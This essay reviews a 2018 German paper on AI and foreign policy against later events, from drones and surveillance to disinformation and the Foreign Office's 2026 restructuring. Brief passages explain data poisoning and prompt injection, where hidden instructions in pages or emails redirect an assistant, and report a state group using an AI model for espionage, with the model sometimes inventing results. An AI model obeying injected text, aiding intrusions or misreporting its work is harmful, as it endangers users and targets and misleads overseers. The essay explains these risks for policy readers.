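Armed groups have learned to use drones. Islamic State dropped grenades from small drones in Mosul, and Hamas used drones against Israeli observation towers in its attack of 7 October 2023. In January 2024 an Iran-backed militia killed three American soldiers in Jordan with a drone, and the Houthis in Yemen have used drones and missiles against ships in the Red Sea. The paper's warning about embassies and diplomats was sensible.

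Very little of this depended on AI. The small drones had pilots, and the long-range ones could fly to coordinates set in advance. The militia and the Houthis, who carried out the longer-range attacks, had support from Iran, so they were not unsophisticated terrorists working alone. Armies have also used drones on a far larger scale. The claim about cost was right, but so far states have been the greater threat.

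That could change, because guidance software developed for Ukraine is easier to copy than a missile factory, and a group that obtained it would no longer need a skilled pilot for the final approach. "Artificial Intelligence and Foreign Policy" was right that arms control would struggle with code written for legitimate civilian purposes. Inspectors can count missiles, but the same object-recognition program might guide a delivery drone or an armed one.

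### Stop signs and hidden instructions

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered so that a machine-learning system misreads it. In the paper's example, a few carefully placed stickers on a stop sign can make an image classifier classify it as a different sign, although a human driver would still recognise it at once. This is possible because the classifier relies on statistical patterns in the pixels, and an attacker can search for a small change to the image that changes how it is classified.

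"Artificial Intelligence and Foreign Policy" also includes manipulated training data under this heading. Researchers usually call this data poisoning, because the attacker corrupts the system while it is learning rather than fooling a finished one. A government buying AI might therefore inspect the finished product carefully and still miss a fault planted months earlier.

According to the paper, there was no effective defence and little hope of one. Researchers have since made progress on images, mainly by training models on altered examples. On a standard test with small pictures, the best model of 2024 correctly classified about 74% of the pictures under attack, compared with 94% when they were unaltered. But the test allows only tiny changes to the pixels, and an attacker in the street has more freedom. A misread sign need not cause a crash, though, since a car may also have maps and other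 sensors.

Language models have made the problem more serious. In an attack called prompt injection, someone hides instructions in a web page or an email, and an AI assistant that reads the text may follow them. This is hard to prevent because the model receives its instructions and the material it is working on as one stream of text. In October 2025, researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, among others, reported that they had broken 12 published defences, most of them with a success rate above 90%. In December, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre warned that there may never be a complete fix, and OpenAI said much the same.

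The pessimism in "Artificial Intelligence and Foreign Policy" has held up, although the worst practical problem turned out to be a different one. The paper does not apply that pessimism to its own idea of sorting embassy reports with machine learning. A modern assistant doing that job would read a lot of text written by outsiders. The safest response is to limit what it can do if someone fools it, for example by requiring approval before it sends messages.

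### Software that attacks networks

Scott and colleagues expected AI to attack networks constantly, enter as many as possible and wait for a useful moment to exploit them. They thought it might also stockpile software flaws that let an attacker in, and that AI-enhanced attacks would have an advantage over purely human ones.

Much of this now looks realistic. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used its Claude model in an espionage campaign against about 30 organisations. The AI did 80–90% of the work, at a speed no human team could match. People still chose the targets and approved the main steps, only a few of the intrusions succeeded, and the model sometimes invented results. Six months earlier the National Cyber Security Centre had judged fully automated advanced attacks unlikely before 2027. Anthropic's case came close to refuting that forecast.

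AI has also become very good at finding software vulnerabilities. In April 2026 Anthropic said that its model Claude Mythos Preview had found thousands of serious ones, including some in every major operating system and web browser. The company restricted access to the model and gave it first to organisations that could repair the software. Until they finished the repairs, Anthropic had something like the stockpile that "Artificial Intelligence and Foreign Policy" warned about, although it had collected the flaws to get them fixed.

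"Artificial Intelligence and Foreign Policy" gives only half a sentence to AI's use in defending against cyber-attack. In a US government contest that ended in August 2025, AI systems found 54 flaws that the organisers had planted in widely used software, and repaired 43 of them. Whether attackers or defenders gain more from AI probably depends on how fast people install the repairs. A large software company may do so within days, while a hospital or a small embassy may take months. For foreign ministries, helping poorer countries repair their systems could be at least as useful as the norms against cyber-attack that the paper discusses.

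### Control over AI itself

"Artificial Intelligence and Foreign Policy" comes closest to discussing loss of control over AI in its passage on cyber-attack, which warns that malicious code could spread in ways its designers never envisioned and could not control afterwards. The paper does not consider whether this might also happen with an AI system that nobody built as a weapon.

*Artificial Intelligence and Foreign Policy* sets the Singularity aside in a clause, noting that "not everyone fears" its "imminent arrival". It discusses catastrophic risk only in relation to weapons, where it calls on governments to extend to AI the kind of planning once reserved for nuclear, chemical and biological arms. A footnote cites Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, probably the best-known book on how people might lose control of a machine more capable than themselves, but for a list of earlier military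 breakthroughs, such as the intercontinental missile.

Concentrating on the near term was defensible for a short paper on diplomacy in 2018, but it left a gap in the security agenda. Export controls and limits on offensive weapons govern who has a dangerous technology and how they use it, so they offer little help if a well-meaning developer cannot control its own system. This problem had become a diplomatic subject by November 2023, when 28 countries, including Germany, the United States and China, named problems of control among the risks of advanced AI at a summit in Britain.

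## What became of its advice on human rights, disinformation and the ministry itself?

Scott and colleagues were right that AI would strengthen surveillance and that automated decisions would repeat old discrimination. Forged media have spread as they expected, but there is little evidence so far that forgeries have decided elections. Germany's Foreign Office (the Auswärtiges Amt) has since done much of what they recommended, though mostly for other reasons. The only activity that clearly grew out of the paper is a research project.

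### Surveillance and censorship

"Artificial Intelligence and Foreign Policy" called AI a "game-changer" for police and intelligence agencies and said the near-term danger was greatest in countries without democracy. The economists Martin Beraja, David Yang and colleagues tested this in a 2023 study using Chinese procurement records. They found that local authorities bought more facial recognition after protests, and that the purchases reduced later unrest.

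"Artificial Intelligence and Foreign Policy" also warned that other authoritarian states might follow China's lead. In a second study, the same economists counted 201 Chinese export deals for facial recognition and 128 American ones. Autocracies and weak democracies were more likely to buy from China, especially in years of unrest, and their elections tended to become less fair afterwards. That doesn't prove that the cameras caused this, because a government that fears unrest may both buy cameras and rig an election.

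Censorship is harder to measure. The American organisation Freedom House found in 2023 that laws in at least 21 countries required or encouraged online platforms to use machine learning to remove unwanted speech. This supports the direction of the forecast, but a count of laws is a poor measure of how much speech is removed.

Democracies use these tools too. Steven Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment found in 2019 that 51% of advanced democracies had AI surveillance, compared with 37% of closed autocracies. Rich countries can afford more of it, and a camera at a German airport serves a different purpose from one outside a mosque in Xinjiang. But the "Snowden contradictions" are hard to avoid when a diplomat who asks another government to respect dissidents' privacy may represent a state that buys similar equipment.

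Germany, for example, protested when Edward Snowden's documents revealed American spying, while its own foreign intelligence service monitored foreigners' communications abroad. In 2020 the Constitutional Court ruled that German basic rights protect those foreigners too, and parliament had to rewrite the law. A year later it emerged that the federal police had bought a version of Pegasus, the Israeli spyware behind the Mexican scandal that Scott and colleagues cite.

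"Artificial Intelligence and Foreign Policy" recommended that governments reconcile security and liberty in "a common strategic plan". It left the safeguards to other parts of government and gave diplomats the job of explaining them to the world. That division of labour is realistic, but it means a foreign ministry could follow the advice perfectly and still have no credible safeguards to explain.

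### Bias without bad data

The best-known test of the claim about discrimination comes from American health care. In 2019, Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues examined an algorithm that hospitals used to choose patients for extra care. Black patients were considerably sicker than white patients with the same score. The score was based on each patient's predicted cost, and the health system had spent less on Black patients than on white patients with the same illnesses. Correcting this would have raised the share of Black patients among those selected for extra care from 18% to 47%.

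Scott and colleagues attributed bias mainly to inadequate training data and programmers' prejudices. In this case the cost data were accurate and the algorithm did not use race. The mistake was to treat cost as a measure of need. Audits funded by the grants that Scott and colleagues proposed would have missed this mistake if they had checked only the data.

### Forged media and Russian campaigns

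"Artificial Intelligence and Foreign Policy" predicted that AI-made forgeries would damage public debate, and cited Russia's interference in the 2016 American election as an early sign of how effective such techniques were. The evidence for that example has weakened. In 2023, Gregory Eady and colleagues found that 1% of the Twitter users they studied had received 70% of the exposure to Russian accounts, and found no measurable effect on users' opinions or votes.

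In 2024 the Alan Turing Institute in London counted 16 viral AI forgeries in the British general election and 11 in the European and French elections combined, and found no clear evidence that any of them changed a result. AI video has improved a lot since then, so these counts are probably a poor guide to the next election. Forgeries can also do harm without changing votes, for example by giving politicians an excuse to dismiss real recordings as fake.

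The Foreign Office has become quite good at exposing such campaigns. In January 2024 its analysts reported that more than 50,000 fake accounts on X had posted over a million German-language messages in a month. Many claimed that the government neglected Germans to help Ukraine. The accounts belonged to a pro-Russian campaign called Doppelgänger, known for copying the websites of real newspapers. In December 2025 the ministry summoned the Russian ambassador and publicly blamed Russia for another campaign, Storm-1516, which had used forged videos to interfere in that year's federal election.

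By 2018 Germany's foreign ministry had a division that monitored narratives on social media, according to a list in SWP's *Diplomacy and Artificial Intelligence* (2022). This matches the paper's advice to learn how digital deception works and share the findings, but Germany also had an obvious reason to do so independent of the paper. In 2016 Russian media spread a false story that migrants had raped a 13-year-old girl in Berlin, and Russia's foreign minister took it up.

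The paper's more ambitious proposal was an international discussion about standards for trustworthy communication "among states and peoples". That has made no progress with Russia. Western governments instead share warnings among themselves, through a G7 mechanism created in 2018 and an EU one created in 2019. This has also become harder, because the United States reportedly stopped cooperating with European countries against disinformation in 2025.

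There is opposition in Germany too. In *Digitale Diplomatie und Debatten über mögliche Zensur* ("Digital Diplomacy and Debates about Possible Censorship"), von Storch, Springer and colleagues (2026) put a long list of questions to the government on behalf of the far-right party AfD. They cite a count by the campaign group Liber-net that the Foreign Office gave about €3.7 million to 28 programmes against disinformation in 2023 and 2024. They argue that disinformation has no clear definition and that the fight against it has become a tool for censoring political opponents. A government spokesman has denied that there is any censorship in Germany.

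The AfD has an interest here, because some of the organisations it asks about have studied its accounts and supporters. Its point about definitions is still fair, but it applies less to exposing fake accounts, where the ministry can show who is pretending to be someone else, than to funding groups that judge whether opinions are misleading. Scott and colleagues did not discuss where to draw the line between the two.

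### Rules based on rights

"Artificial Intelligence and Foreign Policy" recommended that foreign ministries bring human rights and discrimination into international negotiations about AI. Governments have since done more of this than one might have expected in 2018. The main treaty is the AI convention of the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 states that is separate from the EU. It opened for signature in September 2024, and the EU, Britain and the United States signed at once. The convention takes effect after five ratifications, at least three of them by Council of Europe members, and it still lacked these at the end of 2025.

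The convention requires governments to assess the risks that AI poses to human rights, democracy and the rule of law, and to give people a way to complain. Each state may apply these rules directly to private companies or choose other measures. Activities that protect national security are exempt, so the convention doesn't cover much of the surveillance that caused the contradictions Snowden's leaks exposed.

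In August 2025, the UN General Assembly created two bodies for civilian AI, neither of which can make binding rules. One is a scientific panel of 40 experts who summarise the evidence. The Assembly appointed them in February 2026, with the United States voting against. The other is a dialogue among governments, with its first meetings planned for Geneva in July 2026 and New York in 2027.

Germany supported both efforts. The foreign ministry's AI charter, *KI-Charta für das Auswärtige Amt* (2025, first version April 2024), lists the Council of Europe convention and the UN's work among the places where German diplomats should promote rules that fit German values. It also commits the ministry to human rights and non-discrimination in its own use of AI. This is very close to what the paper recommended, but dozens of governments and campaign groups wanted it too.

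Much of the rest happened outside the Foreign Office. The digital ministry led the work on Germany's Strategy for International Digital Policy, which the cabinet adopted in February 2024 and whose nine principles begin with human rights. The European Commission proposed the EU's AI Act, which sets stricter rules for AI that assesses creditworthiness or job applications, the paper's two examples. Since 2019 the development ministry has paid for open training data and local AI expertise in African and Asian countries, probably the nearest German equivalent to the proposed grants. The idea of setting domestic products apart by advertising them as ethical AI appeared in the slogan "AI made in Germany", used in a national strategy of November 2018 that three other ministries led. In Germany the foreign ministry has more often been one participant among several than the hub envisaged in the paper.

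### What the paper led to

The best-documented result is the follow-up project. SNV lists eight publications for it from July 2018 to August 2021, including an outline for a German AI strategy, a paper on AI and human rights, and advice on working with African countries.

The project also corrected some of the 2018 paper's omissions. SNV named specialised hardware as one of the things a country needs to develop AI, and drew attention to the technical bodies that write industry standards, where engineers may settle questions about testing or data quality that diplomats regard as political.

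The Foreign Office cooperated in the project, so its officials could have taken up the ideas. Ralf Beste, one of the four who attended the workshop, later headed the ministry's culture department. But the AI charter, the current digitalisation strategy and the leadership's letters about restructuring don't mention the paper. It may have influenced people who never cited it, but the documents show only that it led to more advice.

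### Forecasting crises and votes

The Foreign Office was already moving towards the kind of data analysis that "Artificial Intelligence and Foreign Policy" suggested. Bressan (2021), in *Crisis Early Warning*, links the ministry's early warning work to the government's 2017 guidelines on crisis prevention. The main product of that work was PREVIEW, a tool that mostly displayed public data on conflicts for officials. A contractor was also helping to set up a forecasting model that would produce a quarterly list of countries at high risk of violence.

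Bressan, a researcher at the Global Public Policy Institute in Berlin, praised the investment but doubted that it changed decisions. The ministries' quarterly meetings to discuss the next 24 months had no real power over foreign policy. The defence ministry was meanwhile paying for a similar forecasting tool of its own. The two teams talked regularly, but the two projects look like the duplication that the authors had hoped to prevent.

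The PREVIEW team also worked with SWP, whose researchers had been cautious in 2018 about using AI to plan foreign policy. Together they trained a model to predict which countries would change their votes on recurring UN resolutions, using past votes and facts about each country, such as its type of government and its memberships in international organisations. SWP then tested the model on a Russian-led resolution of 2019 that began work on a new cybercrime treaty. Germany opposed the resolution, which passed by 79 votes to 60.

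The model listed 37 countries as likely to change their vote. The researchers removed the United States, Canada and South Korea, which were obviously wrong, and compared the rest with what had happened:

| | Country changed its vote | Country did not |
|---|---|---|
| On the list | 21 | 13 |
| Not on the list | 19 | 140 |

The model was right in 83% of cases, which is a small improvement, since predicting no changes at all would have been right in 79%. It was more useful to a diplomat deciding whom to call. Of the 34 countries it predicted would change their vote, about 62% did, compared with 21% of all countries, although it missed almost half of the changes.

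In another experiment, the German company Aleph Alpha gave a language model a summary of a 1931 diplomatic instruction about a planned customs union between Germany and Austria. One of the model's five scenarios mistakenly had Germany trying to exclude Austria from the union. Another suggested bringing in Czechoslovakia, an option that had played little part in the real deliberations. Language models are far better now, so the mistake about Austria no longer reflects what they can do. SWP's recommendation that people judge the scenarios has held up better.

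### From an AI staff to separate desks

The first of the four lessons was to spread technical knowledge through the ministry instead of keeping it in a special office. A restructuring in 2026 is a good test of whether the ministry followed this advice. The table compares the organisation chart that the Auswärtiges Amt published in March 2026 with its August chart.

| Subject | March 2026 | August 2026 |
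|---|---|---|
| AI in foreign policy | Separate coordination staff | Desk in the unit for economic security, investment screening and technology |
| Cyber policy | Unit in a political department | Unit in the new security department, which also covers new technologies |
| AI and data lab | Central department | Central department |
| Disinformation | Strategic communication unit | Same unit, with a desk for coordination |
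| Crisis early warning and foresight | Unit in the crisis prevention department | No unit with this name |

Technology work was already scattered across the ministry in March. The reform abolished the AI coordination staff and moved AI under economic policy. This fits the paper's lesson, but "Artificial Intelligence and Foreign Policy" had also allowed for a central coordinating team, and the new organisation chart shows no obvious successor to the abolished staff. The human rights unit has no AI desk either. The lesson was mainly about whether people on the Brazil or India desks understand AI, which an organisation chart can't show.

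AI does not seem to have been the reason for the change. Von Geyr and Kotsch (2025), the ministry's two top officials, explained the plan to staff in a letter that does not mention AI. They wanted to concentrate on security, international order and the economy, reduce overlap between departments, and give the country desks more control. They also had to cut 8% of posts by the end of the parliamentary term. Wadephul (2026), the foreign minister, wrote to staff the following March that the new structure would bring scattered expertise together. Under that structure, technology was still divided among several desks in several departments.

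### Crisis prevention loses its department

Crisis prevention, stabilisation and humanitarian aid had shared a department, called S. The reform divided its work mainly between the regional departments and a new department for global order. Von Geyr and Kotsch argued that the people who run relations with a country should also direct the German projects there. They promised to keep representing this work forcefully as a whole.

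Welthungerhilfe, a large German aid organisation, warned in its statement *Reform des Auswärtigen Amtes gefährdet unabhängige humanitäre Hilfe* (2025) that the ministry's reform could let politics take over humanitarian aid. The reform also coincided with a 53% fall in federal money for humanitarian aid from 2024 to 2025, according to Chase-Lubitz's *Germany overhauls foreign office amid major humanitarian budget cuts* (2025). Bressan, as summarised in FriEnt's *Die Strukturreform des Auswärtigen Amts*, thinks that strengthening security policy makes sense, but that the ministry must give its hard-won forecasting expertise a prominent place.

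*Merz's Unfinished Foreign Policy Reforms* (2026), a commentary in IP Quarterly, called many of the changes "long overdue". It reported that early warning would move to the security department and foresight to the policy planning staff. The August chart names neither function, though the security department has a unit for current conflicts with a desk for data analysis. The commentary considered it risky to move civilian security assistance to the country desks, partly because the rules for spending public money are complicated. It also noted that the foresight team in the Chancellor's Office had only one person.

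The Foreign Office downgraded this work to prioritize security and economic policy and to save money, not to make room for AI. In 2021, Bressan had recommended combining statistical forecasts with scenarios, and splitting early warning from foresight makes this harder.

### Fewer people, more software

The remaining lessons concern regular revision and recruitment. The ministry does fairly well on revision. In December 2025, the Auswärtiges Amt published *Bessere Außenpolitik durch digitale Unterstützung* ("Better Foreign Policy through Digital Support"), which updates a strategy meant to last until 2027. It made the update early largely because AI and the security situation had changed so much. The ministry also promises milestones and annual progress reports, which resemble the planning cycle proposed in the 2018 paper. The published text does not include the milestones, so outsiders can't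 yet hold the ministry to them.

The strategy also includes an idea for embassy reports very similar to the one in "Artificial Intelligence and Foreign Policy". About 230 missions abroad send these reports to Berlin, and the ministry wants AI to make this "digital treasure" easier to use. Its data lab has built a platform for this, called PLAIN, which it also offers to other ministries.

Recruitment is the weak point. In its strategy, the Foreign Office admits that skilled people are scarce and that vacancies will become harder to fill, while it also has to cut posts. It hopes that training and software will let a smaller staff do more. It does have a chief data scientist, Hans-Christian Mangelsdorf, who had earlier worked with SWP on the voting forecasts. He introduced a workshop for 25 people in person and 25 online, described in the Auswärtiges Amt's *Foreign Policy and Artificial Intelligence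 (AI)* (2025). Training on that scale won't reach a whole foreign service quickly, and diplomats change posts every few years.

The most consequential use of AI may be in visa offices. A short plan by the Foreign Office and the Interior Ministry, *Künstliche Intelligenz in Visumverfahren und Migrationsverwaltung* (AA/BMI, 2025), proposes software that would automate parts of the visa checks and look for patterns that suggest smuggling or fraudulent invitations. The ministries expect shorter waits, especially for skilled workers, and better security. Officials would still make the decisions. The ministries acknowledge that such systems may count as high-risk under the AI Act. They called for a law by the summer of 2026 that would let developers train the systems on real applicants' data, partly to detect and correct discrimination.

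That last argument is reasonable, since checking whether software treats Nigerians unfairly requires data about Nigerians. But the same data can teach the software to repeat old decisions. In 2020, after campaigners challenged it in court, Britain dropped an algorithm that used nationality to help decide which visa applications needed closer scrutiny. More scrutiny led to more refusals, which then made the nationality look riskier. "Artificial Intelligence and Foreign Policy" warned about bias in development aid, but a visa applicant has more to lose from a biased score. The German plan would leave the final decision to an official, who may have little time to question a warning from the software.
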